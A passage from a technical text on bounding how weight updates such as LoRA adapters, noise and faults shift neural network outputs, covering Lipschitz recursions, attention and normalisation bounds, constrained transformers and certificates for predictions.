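Trained updates are not random relative to W. In most adapters, intruders appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the formula predicted. Using the measured overlaps between the update's top direction and W's singular vectors removed about half of this error. Checking all r directions of the update, and taking the first to cross its threshold, removed about half of the remainder. (Adapters that start along W's main directions, which the section on comparing a fine-tuned model with its base covers, violate the assumption by design.)

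Real spectra also lack the sharp edge of a Gaussian matrix. A few singular values often stand far above the rest, and the predicted threshold then depends on the choice of z₀. Moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ typically changed the threshold by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of the models and by more in the other two. This uncertainty is as large as the factor-of-two error allowed for a successful prediction.

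Removing isolated singular values before choosing z₀ improved the ranking of layers but made the predicted thresholds too low. The geometric mean of the thresholds predicted with and without this removal was accurate to within a factor of two for 98% of matrices. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing those results, so its 99.7% score on six adapters from other developers is stronger evidence.

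### Checking an adapter against the threshold

The check takes one SVD of W to find θ̄ and a small QR computation to find ‖E‖₂ = γσ₁(BA). The ratio ‖E‖₂/θ̄ measures how close the adapter is to the threshold. Intruders often appear before this ratio reaches 1, so a value just below 1 is not safe. Across 53 adapters, half of the matrices had intruders at a ratio of about 0.85, and for Mistral-7B that ratio was 0.61.

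The spectrum of W gives θ̄ before training, but σ₁(BA) is known only afterwards, so choosing the scale γ in advance requires an estimate of σ₁(BA) from an earlier run. A smaller γ does not guarantee fewer intruders. At high ranks, Shuttleworth and colleagues found more intruders with α = 8 than with α = 2r, even though α = 8 gives a smaller γ. This happened because training with α = 8 had concentrated the update into fewer directions.

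The learning rate strongly affects how many matrices contain intruders. For rank-256 adapters on Mistral-7B, Xie and Alanwar found them in 3% of matrices at a learning rate of 0.00005, 27% at 0.0001 and 91% at 0.0002. At the 0.0002 rate, with α = 2r, raising the rank from 8 to 256 increased the share from 49% to 91%. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw the opposite trend in RoBERTa, but they lowered the learning rate as the rank rose. At rank 64 on Qwen2.5-7B, changing the scale from α/r to α/√r raised the share from 1% to 66%.

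If the ratio is too high, the simplest remedies are to lower α or retrain at a lower learning rate. On the Mistral adapter with intruders in 91% of matrices, capping α in each layer to aim for a ratio of 0.7 cut the rise in perplexity on ordinary text from 4.71 to 1.77 and slightly improved performance on the new task. Lowering α by the same amount in every layer worked about as well, and halving the learning rate reduced the rise to 1.12. The evidence supports using the threshold to set an adapter's overall strength, but not yet to tune each layer separately.

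## Carrying the bound through a whole network

The theorems so far apply to one layer with a fixed input. In a network, each layer can stretch the shift from earlier layers before adding its own. The simplest way to bound the shift for a whole network is to track its length from one layer to the next.

### The layer-by-layer recursion

Consider a ReLU network with d layers and no biases. Layer i computes hᵢ = Wᵢaᵢ₋₁, where a₀ is the input x and aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ). The last layer has no ReLU, so the output is h_d. If tildes mark the updated network, the shift in layer i is

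h̃ᵢ − hᵢ = (Wᵢ + Eᵢ)(ãᵢ₋₁ − aᵢ₋₁) + Eᵢaᵢ₋₁

The first term is the earlier shift after it passes through the updated layer. The second is the shift that the layer's own update would cause on the original activations. ReLU cannot lengthen a shift, so if Δᵢ is the length of h̃ᵢ − hᵢ, then

Δᵢ ≤ ‖Wᵢ + Eᵢ‖₂ Δᵢ₋₁ + ‖Eᵢ‖₂‖aᵢ₋₁‖, starting from Δ₀ = 0

Biases cancel out of this recursion unless the update changes them too. If it does, the length of the bias change is added to the right-hand side. A nonlinearity with a Lipschitz constant above 1 multiplies Δᵢ₋₁ by that constant. For GELU, whose constant is about 1.13, this alone makes the bound for a 40-layer network more than 100 times larger.

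Unrolling the recursion gives one term per layer: the shift that the layer's update introduces, times the norms of all the updated layers after it. Without biases, ‖aᵢ₋₁‖ is at most ‖x‖ times the product of the earlier norms. Let ρᵢ = ‖Eᵢ‖₂/‖Wᵢ‖₂ be the relative update size in layer i. Since ‖Wᵢ + Eᵢ‖₂ ≤ (1 + ρᵢ)‖Wᵢ‖₂, the sum collapses to

Δ_d ≤ ‖x‖ · ‖W₁‖₂⋯‖W_d‖₂ · [(1 + ρ₁)⋯(1 + ρ_d) − 1]

Neyshabur and colleagues state a slightly looser version as Lemma 2 of their paper, where it supports a theorem about generalisation. If every ρᵢ is at most 1/d, then

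Δ_d ≤ e · ‖x‖ · ‖W₁‖₂⋯‖W_d‖₂ · (ρ₁ + … + ρ_d)

The factor e ≈ 2.718 comes from the condition on ρᵢ. The proof bounds the norm of each updated layer by (1 + 1/d)‖Wᵢ‖₂, the largest value the condition allows. Over d layers, the extra factors multiply to (1 + 1/d)ᵈ, which is always below e. The constant could be reduced to e − 1 ≈ 1.72, because under the same condition the bracket in the unrolled recursion is at most e − 1 times the sum of the ρᵢ.

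The lemma is convenient because each layer contributes only its relative update size. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's does not change a ReLU network's output, and it does not change the bound either if the updates scale in the same way. However, the lemma, unlike the recursion, limits the relative update size, and this limit tightens with depth, from 25% in a four-layer network to 2.5% in a 40-layer one.

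### Four layers and forty

An example network has four layers of spectral norm 1.5, an input of length 1 and weight updates of relative size 1%. Each ‖Eᵢ‖₂ is then 0.015, and each updated layer has spectral norm at most 1.515.

| Layer | Largest input to the layer | Earlier shift, stretched | New shift | Bound on Δᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.045 |
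| 3 | 2.25 | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 3.375 | 0.155 | 0.051 | 0.206 |

The output shifts by at most 0.21, which is 4.1% of 5.06, the longest output that four such layers can produce. Lemma 2 gives a bound of 2.718 × 5.06 × 0.04 = 0.55. This is larger almost entirely because of the factor e, since 1.01⁴ − 1 is only slightly more than 0.04.

With 40 layers, the recursion gives a bound of 5.4 million and the lemma gives 12 million. The bound is useless because the product of the norms, 1.5⁴⁰, is about 11 million. The accumulation of 40 small updates is not the cause, since the recursion's bound is 49% of the longest possible output.

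No bound that uses only the spectral norms and the input length can improve on the recursion, because some networks reach it exactly. In a 40-layer network with one neuron per layer, every weight equal to 1.5 and every update equal to 0.015, the input 1 gives an output shift of 5.4 million, which is the same as the recursion's bound.

### Why wide networks stay far below the bound

Multiplying spectral norms amounts to assuming that each layer's worst direction lines up with the next layer's. The shift grows by the full factor of 1.5 in each layer only if it leaves one layer along the top right singular vector of the next and ReLU passes it on unchanged. This alignment is automatic in a network with one neuron per layer, where there is only one direction, but in a layer with 4,096 neurons, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular.

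Misalignment matters even with two neurons per layer. Suppose the odd-numbered layers have W = diag(1.5, 0.5) and the even-numbered ones have W = diag(0.5, 1.5). Every spectral norm is 1.5, but each layer shrinks the coordinate that the previous one stretched, so each pair of layers scales both coordinates by 0.75. After 40 layers, a unit input produces an output of length at most 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.0032. Increasing every weight by 1% shifts the output by at most 0.0016, while the recursion gives a bound of 5.4 million.

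The same effect occurs in ReLU networks with a standard initialisation, which gives each weight in a layer with n inputs a variance of 2/n. The layer then doubles the mean squared length of its input and ReLU halves it, so signals keep roughly the same length at any depth if the layers are wide. But the spectral norm of each square layer is about 2√2 ≈ 2.83, and over 40 layers the product is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. If independent Gaussian noise with a relative size of 1% is added to every layer's weights, the 40 contributions add like independent errors, and the output typically shifts by about √40 × 1% ≈ 6% of its length. The recursion's bound on this shift is nearly 6 × 10¹⁷ for an output of length 1.4.

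Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly would avoid this looseness, but *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) cites earlier work showing that this is NP-hard even for fully connected networks. Intermediate methods give tighter bounds than the product.

Orthogonal weight matrices avoid the problem because they preserve the length of every vector, so they have no worst direction to misalign. In a 40-layer network of such matrices, 1% updates shift the output for a unit input by at most 0.49. *LipNeXt* (2026) accordingly treats orthogonal matrices as fundamental to building networks with Lipschitz constant 1.

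Measuring the activations of an ordinary network tightens the bound but can still leave it very large. Suppose the activations in the 40-layer example have length 1 throughout, instead of growing towards the maximum. Using those lengths in the recursion lowers the bound only from 5.4 million to about 480,000, because the norms of the later layers still multiply every shift. The measurements also show where an update is potentially most harmful. The bound on the output shift is about 110,000 if only the first layer is updated, and 0.015 if only the last layer is updated.

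### A first-order estimate at real inputs

The product of norms covers every possible input. At a particular input, the network's Jacobians show how much the later layers stretch a small shift in the directions that the input actually uses. Let Jᵢ be the Jacobian of the output with respect to hᵢ. For small updates,

h̃_d − h_d ≈ J₁E₁a₀ + J₂E₂a₁ + … + J_dE_da_{d−1}

In a ReLU network, Jᵢ is the product of the later weight matrices with the columns for inactive units replaced by zeros. Its spectral norm can be far smaller than the product of the separate norms, because one matrix can shrink directions that another stretches. In the example with alternating diagonal layers, J₂ has a norm of at most 0.75¹⁹ ≈ 0.004, whereas the product of the 38 later layers' norms is about 5 million.

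If E is known and only a few inputs matter, running the original and updated networks on those inputs gives the exact shift. The formula is useful when E isn't known yet, because replacing each term with ‖Jᵢ‖₂‖Eᵢ‖₂‖aᵢ₋₁‖ estimates the largest shift that any small update of a given size could cause at that input. Power iteration can estimate ‖Jᵢ‖₂ without building the matrix, using matrix-vector products from automatic differentiation. The separate terms also show which layers contribute most.

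The terms partly cancel when the errors are independent and random, as in the 6% example, but they don't cancel in the same way when the update is a gradient step. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, a plain gradient step with learning rate η has Eᵢ = −η(Jᵢᵀg)aᵢ₋₁ᵀ. Layer i then contributes −η‖aᵢ₋₁‖²JᵢJᵢᵀg, whose component along g is never positive, so all the layers push the output in the direction that lowers the loss. Optimisation methods such as deep relative trust, covered in the section on training steps, have to allow for this accumulation.

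A Jacobian-based estimate is tighter, but it is not a guaranteed bound. A Jacobian at one input gives no information about distant inputs, and even at that input the estimate can be too low.

One reason is that the first-order estimate omits the higher-order terms, which contain updates from two or more layers. In the 40-layer network with one neuron per layer, the estimate is 0.40 × 11 million ≈ 4.4 million, 18% below the true shift. With four layers, it is only 1.5% too low.

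ReLU units that switch on or off cause a different error. Suppose a unit's input is −0.01, so its output and derivative are both zero. An update that raises the input by 0.03 makes the unit output 0.02. If the next layer multiplies this by 100, the output shifts by 2, but the first-order estimate of the shift is zero. The estimate would be correct if the update were a third as large, but the derivative gives no way to determine how small the update must be.

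A modified calculation can restore the guarantee at a given input. ReLU turns any change c in a unit's input into a change of s·c, for some slope s between 0 and 1. The sum above becomes exact if each Jacobian uses the updated weights and these slopes. For a unit whose input is u, the slope remains 0 or 1 as long as the change in u is smaller than |u|. The recursion bounds that change by

‖row of Wᵢ + Eᵢ‖ Δᵢ₋₁ + ‖row of Eᵢ‖‖aᵢ₋₁‖

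where the rows are those that belong to the unit. Any unit that passes this test keeps its slope, and only the others need a worst-case allowance. The test works best in early layers. Deeper in the network Δᵢ₋₁ grows, more units fail, and the result moves back towards the product of norms.

In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) chose a first-order approximation for this kind of problem. They studied chips on which individual neurons fail at random and output zero, which has the same effect as removing those neurons' weights. Spectral bounds were too loose for this purpose because these bounds grow exponentially with depth, and the norm of a trained layer is rarely below 1. They instead estimated the mean and variance of the output error from the derivative of the output with respect to each neuron's failure.

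The formulas assume that neurons fail with a probability of at most about one in a thousand, that layers have at least about 100 neurons, and that neighbouring neurons compute similar functions, with bounded first and second derivatives as the layers widen. The neglected part of the mean error is then of order (p + 1/n)², where p is the failure probability and n is the layer's width. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that the approximation fails for ReLU and that certifying a network requires a precise bound on the neglected part. Without that bound, the result describes typical failures of smooth networks and does not limit the effect of every possible update.

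### Residual connections

Transformers contain parts that the ReLU recursion doesn't cover. The first is the residual connection, which adds the output of a branch g to the branch's input, so that x becomes x + g(x). The branch is either an attention layer or an MLP (a small fully connected network).

If the updated branch has Lipschitz constant L, and the update shifts its output by at most τ on the original input, then a shift of length Δ grows to at most

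(1 + L)Δ + τ

The 1 in 1 + L is the copy of the shift that the connection carries past the branch, so the bound cannot shrink, however small L is. With L = 1 the bound doubles at every branch, and 40 branches that each add a shift of 0.01 give a bound of about 10¹⁰ on the total shift. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the doubling can happen when the branch returns its own input, because x + g(x) is then 2x.

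Scaling down the branches removes this dependence on depth. The vision transformer introduced in *LipsFormer* (2023) has Lipschitz continuous components and multiplies each branch by a factor α. If α = 1/N, where N is the number of branches, and κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any branch, the whole stack has a constant of at most (1 + κ/N)ᴺ ≤ exp(κ). For κ = 1, the bound exp(κ) is about 2.72 at any depth.

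The same scaling also limits the effect of updates. Each branch now adds τ/N, and the total shift is at most τ(exp(κ) − 1)/κ. The 40 branches that could produce a shift of 10¹⁰ now produce at most 0.017. Ordinary transformers have no fixed factor of 1/N, so this bound applies only to networks built with one.

### Normalisation

Layer normalisation takes a vector x with n entries, subtracts their mean from each entry, and divides the result by √(s² + ε), where s is the standard deviation of the entries and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset.

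Dividing by s amplifies any shift in a vector whose entries barely vary. Soltanalian (2026), in *When Can Depth Replace Precision?*, bounds the Lipschitz constant by ‖γ‖∞/√ε, where ‖γ‖∞ is the largest absolute gain. With gains of 1 and the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 316. If this factor appeared once in each of 40 successive blocks, it would multiply a product bound by about 10¹⁰⁰.

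The factor reaches 316 only when s is close to zero. At an input with standard deviation s, the local factor is at most ‖γ‖∞/√(s² + ε), which is about 1 for s = 1 and about 95 for s = 0.01. A shift of length Δ can lower s by at most Δ/√n. As long as s is larger than Δ/√n, the factor is therefore at most

‖γ‖∞/(s − Δ/√n)

for the whole shift, not just an infinitesimal one. With n = 4,096, s = 1 and Δ = 6.4, this gives 1.11. Measuring the smallest s on the inputs of interest replaces the factor of 316 with one that is usually much closer to 1, but the resulting bound covers only those inputs.

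Normalisation also caps the shift. Before the offset is added, the output has length at most √n‖γ‖∞, so if the gain and offset stay the same, two outputs can differ by at most 2√n‖γ‖∞, whatever happened in earlier layers. For n = 4,096 and gains of 1, the cap is 128. Bounds such as 10¹⁰⁰ are therefore far above any shift the network can produce, although the cap holds for any two vectors of length at most 64.

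### Changes in attention scores

An attention layer lets each token collect information from other tokens. A query matrix W_Q turns a token x into a query W_Qx, and a key matrix W_K turns a token y into a key W_Ky, each with d_k entries. The score between them is their dot product divided by √d_k. A softmax turns the scores for each query into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these to average the tokens' value vectors.

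When updates E_Q and E_K change both matrices, the score changes by

[(E_Qx)ᵀ(W_Ky) + (W_Qx)ᵀ(E_Ky) + (E_Qx)ᵀ(E_Ky)]/√d_k

The first two terms are the effects of each update alone, and the third is a cross term that appears only when both matrices change. Hence the change is at most

‖x‖‖y‖(‖E_Q‖₂‖W_K‖₂ + ‖W_Q‖₂‖E_K‖₂ + ‖E_Q‖₂‖E_K‖₂)/√d_k

Updating the queries changes the scores in proportion to the size of the keys, and vice versa. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K leaves every score unchanged but doubles the effect of a given E_K. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) bounds the worst-case change in the scores for inputs of unit length, suggests the spectral norm as the natural measure, and adjusts the learning rates of the query and key weights to control this change.

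Small relative updates can change the attention scores a great deal. Suppose each token vector has 4,096 entries and is normalised to length 64, both matrices have spectral norm 1, and d_k is 128. The largest possible score is then 64 × 64/√128 ≈ 362. Updates of relative size 1% to both matrices can change it by 2.01%, or 7.3. If one score rises by 7.3 and the others stay fixed, the ratio of its attention weight to each of the others grows by a factor of about 1,400.

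### Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

The calculation above keeps the inputs to the attention layer fixed. If an earlier layer has changed, those inputs change too. Kim and colleagues proved that, for any dot-product attention layer with nonzero weight matrices, no single factor limits how much the layer can amplify that change.

The proof differentiates the output for one token with respect to that token. With one-dimensional tokens, the derivative includes the attention-weighted variance of all the tokens, times a constant that depends on the query and key weights. If the token is zero, all its scores are zero, so it attends equally to every token. The variance is then the ordinary variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

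Suppose three tokens are at 0, R and −R, and the constant and the value weight are both 1. By symmetry, the first token's output is zero. The derivative of that output with respect to the first token is (2R² + 1)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. The slope stays steep over a finite distance. With R = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes two of its scores from 0 to 1 and −1, and its output rises from 0 to about 57.5.

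Limiting the size of the inputs restores a Lipschitz constant, because the derivative is continuous and therefore bounded on any closed, bounded set. The constant depends on the limit, and in the example it grows with R². The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes dot-product attention as locally Lipschitz, with bounds that grow with sequence length and input size.

In many transformers, a normalisation step just before attention limits the length of each token. A normalised token has length at most √n‖γ‖∞ plus the length of the offset, so normalisation and attention together have a finite Lipschitz constant if ε > 0. The constant can still be very large, because it combines the factor 1/√ε from normalisation with an attention bound that grows with the square of the token length. For tokens of length 64, that square is 4,096.

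Several redesigned attention layers give smaller or simpler constants. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. If the query and key matrices are equal, the resulting layer has a Lipschitz constant for unbounded inputs, and their bound on it in the Euclidean norm grows roughly like √N·log N for N tokens. Forcing the two matrices to be equal reduced performance, so *LipsFormer* uses the cosine similarity between queries and keys, with a small smoothing term to avoid dividing by zero.

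### An error budget for a transformer block

Soltanalian combines bounds of this kind into an error budget for a complete transformer block, as part of a theory of when extra low-precision layers can replace numerical precision. The block applies attention and an MLP in parallel, each after its own normalisation. The budget assumes limits on the lengths of the activations and has a separate term for the error from each part of the block.

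Let B_Q, B_K and B_V be the maximum lengths of the query, key and value vectors, and let η_Q, η_K and η_V be the largest shifts in those vectors. In the MLP, W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, R is the maximum length of an input vector, B_φ is the maximum length of the nonlinearity's output, and L_φ is the nonlinearity's Lipschitz constant. If the biases are unchanged, the budget contains the following bounds.

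| Part of the block | Largest shift |
|---|---|
| Attention scores | η_S = [η_Q(B_K + η_K) + B_Qη_K]/√d_k |
| Output of one head | η_V + B_Vη_S |
| After the output matrix W_O | ‖W_O + E_O‖₂(η_V + B_Vη_S) + B_V‖E_O‖₂ |
| MLP | ‖E₂‖₂B_φ + ‖W₂ + E₂‖₂L_φ‖E₁‖₂R |

The second row uses the fact that if no score changes by more than η_S, the absolute changes in the softmax's attention weights add up to at most η_S. The constant here is 1 rather than the 1/2 in the background section because that section measures the scores and the weights with the same norm. In a layer with several heads, the heads' errors are combined by root-sum-square before the output matrix acts on them.

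The budget for the whole block is the sum of the attention and MLP errors, plus the shift in each normalised input multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the branch that receives it. Those constants are finite only because the budget limits the activations. Any scale factors on the two branches multiply their errors, and changes in those factors add further terms.

For example, let d_k = 64, B_Q = B_K = 8 and B_V = 4, so that no score exceeds 8 in absolute value, and suppose 1% weight updates shift the queries, keys and values by at most 1% of their maximum lengths. Then η_S is 0.16, and the head's output shifts by at most 0.04 + 4 × 0.16 = 0.68, or 17% of its maximum length. Changes in the attention weights account for 94% of that bound. By comparison, the bound for a ReLU MLP with two matrices of norm 2 and 1% updates is only 2% of its maximum output.

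In general, the head's relative shift is roughly the relative update size times 1 + 2M, where M is the largest possible score. In the earlier example, with scores up to 362, the bound on η_S was 7.3. The absolute differences between two sets of attention weights can never sum to more than 2, so the budget gives no information in that case. Using the scores that occur on real inputs would make the bound smaller but, as before, less general.

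The budget's advantage over a single product of norms is that it identifies the part responsible for a large bound. It also shows why an error in the weights alone cannot certify a block: the same rounding error matters more when the queries and keys are long. (Measurements of how rounding errors travel through real models belong to the section on quantisation.)

### Transformers trained with enforced Lipschitz constants

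One can train a transformer so that its Lipschitz bound stays below a chosen value, instead of bounding the model after training. Such a bound limits how much the output can change when the inputs change. It also matters for weight changes because, as Newhouse and colleagues explain, a network's sensitivity to the weights of its early layers depends on how sensitive the later layers are to their inputs.

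They replaced the residual connections with weighted averages that give each branch a weight of one over the number of layers. They also divided attention scores by d_k instead of √d_k, divided GELU by its largest slope, and removed layer normalisation. After every training step, they capped the spectral norm of each weight matrix, rescaled for matrices that are not square. One method, spectral normalisation, divides the whole matrix by a factor. Another, the spectral soft cap, mainly shrinks the singular values near the limit. Both work best with Muon, an optimiser whose steps have a known spectral norm.

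The bound first limits the size of the activations in each layer, then uses those limits to bound the attention layers. It measures a change by taking the root-mean-square of the change's entries at each token and using the largest value.

On Shakespeare text, a transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy. The next table gives results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy there is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

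| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The constrained model that matched the ordinary transformer also needed four times as much training text. Its bound is useless as a guarantee because it allows an input change of 10⁻⁷, about the size of a rounding error, to change the output by as much as 10²⁵⁷. The model with a bound of 10 offers a meaningful limit, but it predicts only about half as many tokens correctly.

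The bound depends so strongly on the cap because the weighted averages prevent growth with depth only if the weight norms and activations stay at or below 1. With a cap of 8 or 16, the bound again multiplies across layers.

The largest activation was 160 across a batch of 393,000 tokens. Newhouse and colleagues take activations this small as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. This evidence is indirect, since a function with small outputs can still change steeply, and the model's true Lipschitz constant remains unknown. The capped models also trained stably without layer normalisation, whereas the same architecture without caps diverged.

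They tested sensitivity directly only on small image classifiers. Two fully connected networks were both about 45% accurate on unmodified images, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,619. The network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly as adversarial changes to the images grew. The two networks also used different optimisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cap.

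Leaving attention out has been more successful for certification at scale. *LipNeXt* reports better certified accuracy than earlier methods on four image datasets and extends Lipschitz-based certification to models with billions of parameters. It borrows other design choices from transformers but avoids attention, which it describes as lacking straightforward Lipschitz control.

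## Turning a bound into a guarantee about predictions

A classifier predicts the class with the highest score, so an update can change the prediction only by moving another score past the top one. Suppose an update shifts the output vector by r. The lead of the predicted class a over another class b then changes by rₐ − r_b, the dot product of r with a vector that has 1 in position a, −1 in position b and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the lead changes by at most √2‖r‖. The margin γ is the smallest lead over any other class, and the prediction therefore stays the same as long as

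‖r‖ < γ/√2

No threshold larger than γ/√2 would be safe, because a shift that lowers the top score by γ/2 and raises the runner-up by γ/2 has length γ/√2 and produces a tie.

Together with a bound on the output shift, this condition gives a certificate, which is a proof that no weight update up to a stated size changes the prediction on a given input. The certificate does not show that the prediction is correct.

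### Certifying the four-layer network

The previous section's example had four layers of spectral norm 1.5 and an input of length 1. If no layer's relative update size exceeds ρ, the recursion limits the output shift to 5.06[(1 + ρ)⁴ − 1]. With a margin of 1, the prediction cannot change if the shift stays below 0.707, which allows updates of about 3.3% per layer. Lemma 2 bounds the shift by 2.718 × 5.06 × 4ρ, which guarantees the same prediction only for updates up to 1.3% per layer.

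With 40 such layers and the same margin, the recursion certifies a relative update size of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic (about 6 × 10⁻⁸). With 40 orthogonal layers, it certifies 1.3%. However, a margin of 1 is harder to reach in the orthogonal network because a unit input produces an output of length at most 1, which limits the margin to about 1.05 with ten classes.

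Bounding the lead directly, instead of the length of the whole output shift, gives a stronger certificate. The lead of a over b depends on the last weight matrix only through the difference between two of its rows, wₐ − w_b. This difference has length at most √2 times the matrix's spectral norm, or 2.12 in the example. If every such difference has length 1, the four-layer network tolerates updates of up to 5.3%.

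The certificate is exact for an update to the last layer alone. If that layer receives activations h, the smallest update that produces a tie has spectral norm γ/(√2‖h‖). This update subtracts a multiple of h from row a and adds the same multiple to the runner-up's row. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) uses a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights to give a closed-form expression for the smallest update that changes a prediction. If the margin changes by at most K times the size of the update, no update smaller than γ/K can change the prediction. When K is only an upper bound, γ/K is still a valid certificate, but the smallest update that changes the prediction may be much larger.

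### Limits on individual weights

Rounding usually comes with a limit ε on the change in each weight, not a limit on the spectral norm of the change. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) derives margin bounds for this case. If each weight in a layer changes by at most ε, each of the layer's outputs changes by at most ε‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. Each later hidden layer can multiply the largest of these changes by up to its largest row sum of absolute weights. The last layer can multiply it by up to the sum of the absolute values of the entries of wₐ − w_b. If only the last layer changes, the lead changes by at most 2ε‖z‖₁, and some weight change within the limit ε reaches this bound.

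For the last layer, this bound can be much tighter than a spectral one. With 1,000 classes and n inputs, an update with entries of ±ε can have a spectral norm of ε√(1,000n), and a certificate based on this norm is at least 22 times weaker.

In hidden layers, the entrywise bound is usually looser. A 4,096-wide layer with the standard ReLU initialisation has a spectral norm of about 2.83 but a largest row sum of about 75, so each such layer after the update multiplies the entrywise bound by about 75. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* similarly describes the bounds of Tsai and colleagues as pessimistic because they multiply the norms of all the layers that follow.

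### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation tracks a range of possible values for each unit instead of multiplying norms. If a unit's input z lies between −1 and 2, ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at most 2(z + 1)/3. Replacing the ReLU with these two lines makes it possible to carry linear bounds through the network.

Weight updates are harder to handle than input changes because uncertain weights multiply uncertain activations. If a weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and an activation between 0.9 and 1.1, each is uncertain by 10%, but their product lies between 0.405 and 0.605, an uncertainty of about 20%.

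*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains the trade-off between exact and relaxation-based certification for input changes. Exact certification is NP-complete, so it takes a lot of computation even for small networks. Relaxation takes less computation and never certifies a prediction that can change, but it may fail to certify a stable one.

Weng and colleagues applied certification to weights in 2020, computing regions of parameter space in which the prediction cannot change. Tsai and colleagues object that this method needs an extra optimisation step and more computation than their own bound. They also credit it with showing that training a network to be less sensitive to weight changes helps it keep its accuracy after quantisation.

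### Random noise and faults

A spectral certificate can also cover random noise. Suppose the layers in the four-layer example are 4,096 wide, and each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.00037. The tail bound for Gaussian matrices then gives a probability above 99.998% that every layer's update stays within the 3.3% limit. The recursion still assumes the worst case at every layer.

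El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate the typical error instead, for neurons that fail independently with a small probability. They call a network (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if its error reaches ε with probability at most δ. By Chebyshev's inequality, δ can be the variance of the error divided by (ε − mean)². For example, if the error has mean 0.001 and standard deviation 0.002, it reaches 0.009 with probability at most 1/16.

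Taking the median output of several copies of the network lowers the probability that the error reaches 0.009, and it does so quickly as copies are added. With 20 copies that fail independently, the median's error is that large only if at least ten copies have errors that large, which has a probability of about one in ten million.

Estimating the mean and variance takes about as long as one forward pass, whereas an exact calculation could need 2ⁿ passes for n neurons. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the algorithm met an error limit of 0.009 with failure probability 10⁻⁵, using 20 copies of a network with a 500-neuron layer.

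El-Mhamdi and colleagues also tested whether their estimates could identify which of two networks had the higher dropout rate in training. Dropout switches off random neurons, which prepares a network for neuron failures. The estimated variance gave the wrong order for 3.6% of pairs, compared with 25% to 32% for quantities based on spectral norms and 41% for the estimated mean. These estimates certify only networks that meet the smoothness conditions in the previous section, which rule out ReLU.

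The four approaches cover different sets of updates, so their certified sizes are not directly comparable.

| Method | Updates covered | Cost | Size certified or tested | Main source of looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral recursion | Any update with a limited spectral norm in each layer | One norm per layer and one forward pass | 3.3% per layer in the four-layer example | Assumes that the worst directions of all layers align |
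| Entrywise bound (Tsai and colleagues) | Any change of at most ε in each weight | Row sums and one forward pass | For the last layer alone, ε below γ/(2‖z‖₁) | Multiplies row sums, which are large in wide layers |
| Linear relaxation | A region around the trained weights | Extra optimisation | Varies with the network and input | Replaces each ReLU and product with a wider range |
| Random faults (El-Mhamdi and colleagues) | Independent neuron failures, with probability up to about 0.001 | About one forward pass | Error below 0.009 with probability 99.999% on MNIST, using 20 copies | Chebyshev's inequality, which allows for any error distribution |

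Certificates for input changes cover much larger models than certificates for weight changes. LipNeXt extends input certificates to networks with billions of parameters, but recent work on weight changes has mostly produced theory and training methods. Networks designed for input certificates could also be a good starting point for weight certificates, since their layers have norms close to 1, as in the orthogonal example.

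*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) studies how to train networks to tolerate weight changes, but does not guarantee that their predictions will stay the same. One method adds random noise to the weights during training. The other, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains against harmful changes to the weights. It can find solutions that tolerate noise, but its gradients vanish when the perturbations are large. Varying the strength of the perturbations during training reduced this problem and improved both methods. The paper also demonstrates the methods on simulated analogue hardware.

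### From noise tolerance to a generalisation bound

Tolerance to weight noise can also limit a network's error on new data. If small changes to the weights barely affect the outputs, a few digits per weight are enough to describe the network, so it can memorise less about its training examples.

PAC-Bayes theory turns this idea into a theorem. Before seeing the data, we choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over weights. Training then produces a particular set of weights, and adding random noise turns it into a second distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far this distribution is from the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training examples, the average true error of the noisy networks exceeds their average training error by at most

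2√(2(KL + ln(2N/δ))/(N − 1))

More noise reduces KL but can raise the training error. Neyshabur and colleagues use the margin to determine how much noise the network can tolerate. Their proof has five steps.

1. **Relate the noisy network to the original.** Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise moves every score by less than γ/4 on every allowed input. Every margin then moves by less than γ/2. If the original network misclassifies an input, the noisy network's margin there is below γ/2. If the noisy network has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, the original has a margin below γ. Applying PAC-Bayes between these two comparisons bounds the original network's true error by the share of training examples with margin at most γ, plus 4√((KL + ln(6N/δ))/(N − 1)).
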